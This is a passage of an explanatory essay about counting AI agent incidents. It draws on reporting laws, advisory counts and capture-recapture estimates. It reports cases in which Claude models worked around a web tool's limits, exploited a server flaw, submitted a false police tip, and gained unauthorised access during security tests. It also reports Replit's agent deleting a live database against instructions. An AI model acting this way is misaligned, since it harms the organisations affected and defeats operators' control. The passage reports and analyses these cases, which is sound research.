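In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases that illustrate most of these obstacles. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that took unintended actions on real websites. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude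 "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a made-up sighting through a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police about ten days later (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days, even though both organisations had the text in their records.

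It is unclear whether the tip involved an instruction conflict. Southern reports that Claude's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. In another case, the same model was instructed to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. Claude broke one of two compatible instructions, since an agent can fill in a form without submitting it.

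ITmedia also describes a website that required visitors to accept terms before using its data. Claude Mythos 5 used an application on the site to accept them and got the data. Whether this is a conflict depends on the definition, because the website's condition was at odds with the task, but a web page normally has no authority over the model under OpenAI's ranking. Someone cataloguing conflicts from Anthropic's report could reasonably list several of the cases or none.

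Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some of what happened, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers can't resolve this by looking up the details. The cases also come from tests and from Anthropic's own use of Claude, so even a complete list wouldn't give a rate for customers.

### Openness raises the count

Anthropic had so many cases to report partly because it kept looking for them. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic could calculate this rate because it knew how many runs it had searched, but the rate measures break-ins during security tests rather than instruction conflicts.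 Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026).

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much wider search that followed, which covered 481 million transcripts in two stages. The review later expanded to evaluations that browse real websites, training environments with internet access, and internal use, which is where the October cases came from. The false tip would still be unexplained spam if Anthropic had stopped searching in July.

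Suppose two providers each have 100 incidents a year. One finds and publishes 50, while the other finds ten and publishes five. A public list would make the more careful provider look ten times worse, and the other would benefit from checking less.

Totals of security advisories are just as easy to misread. An advisory is a public notice about a flaw in a piece of software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the highest totals among AI agent projects, from a report by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security:

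| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, has five times as many advisories in the table as Roo-Code, but that doesn't show it is five times as dangerous. A project may have more advisories because it has more code, because more researchers examine it, or because its owners publish flaws that others would fix quietly. The counts also don't measure how often attackers exploited each flaw, which can range from never to thousands of times. Many software flaws are also unrelated to conflicting instructions.

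### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could weaken the incentive to keep quiet, but current laws cover events far more serious than most instruction conflicts. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

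California's definition covers death or injury caused by a stolen or altered model, or by a model that its developer can no longer control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither a wrongly promised refund nor the false tip in Philadelphia comes close to meeting this definition.

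The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the shoe shop's assistant obeyed the planted line and emailed a customer's order history to a stranger, a lawyer could argue that this counts because it breached data protection law. An ordinary conflict between a user and a system prompt would not count as a serious incident.

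Deadlines also do little about unnoticed incidents, because they start running only when the company discovers the incident. If these laws had covered the false tip, Anthropic's ten days would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found it. The American reporting duties fall on developers of advanced models, so they don't require a shop to report a conflict it discovers in its own assistant.

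Reports to a government may not become public either. California exempts them from its public-records law and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries instead. The summaries could eventually give a useful count of catastrophes and near-catastrophes, but the number of everyday conflicts would remain unknown.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch more. The share of marked fish in the second catch roughly equals the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists of incidents.

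Suppose one database has 60 conflict incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The first database then contains 12 of the second's 40, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general,

total ≈ (entries in list A × entries in list B) ÷ entries in both.

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so the estimate implies that 112 are missing from both. Because only 12 incidents appear on both lists, the estimated total has a margin of error of about 75 either way from chance alone.

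The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But databases that draw on the same newspapers will tend to contain the same incidents. Suppose there really were 200 incidents, and newspapers covered 80 of them. One database picks up 60 of those 80 and the other picks up 40, independently of each other. They would share about 60 × 40 ÷ 80 = 30 incidents, and the formula would give

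60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80.

That is the number of incidents that reached the newspapers, so the estimate misses the other 120. Adding a third database based on the same newspapers would still leave them out.

The estimate can also be too high. If one list specialises in security flaws and the other in consumer complaints, they will overlap too little. The same happens if an editor doesn't realise that two entries describe the same event, which is a real risk when a company withholds names and dates. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267.

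The method would work better with very different sources, such as a provider's internal reviews and complaints from operators, than with two databases of news stories. It would still estimate only how many incidents occurred. Calculating a rate also requires the number of uses over the same period, which for most products only the provider or the operator knows.

### When one case is enough

Defenders of public evidence can reply that many questions don't need a representative sample, because a single well-documented case proves that something can happen. Help Net Security recounts that a coding assistant on the platform Replit deleted a company's live database in 2025, with no attacker involved and despite explicit instructions to change nothing. An engineer deciding whether to let an agent alter a live database has good reason to take that case seriously, even without knowing how often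 such deletions happen.

Incidents are worth collecting even in a biased dataset, which can prove that a problem exists and sometimes supports comparisons within a single source even when its overall rate is wrong. Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints made up 49% of the problems in agents that developers run from a command line, compared with 32% for agents built into code editors. The command-line sessions came from both of their datasets and the editor sessions from only one, so the gap could have been a difference between the datasets. Using only the SpecStory sessions narrowed it to 45% against 32%. Different agents or different tasks might explain the remaining gap.

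The absence of a kind of conflict from public sources is poor evidence that it is rare. Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but a news search in early September for AI agents doing this would have found nothing.
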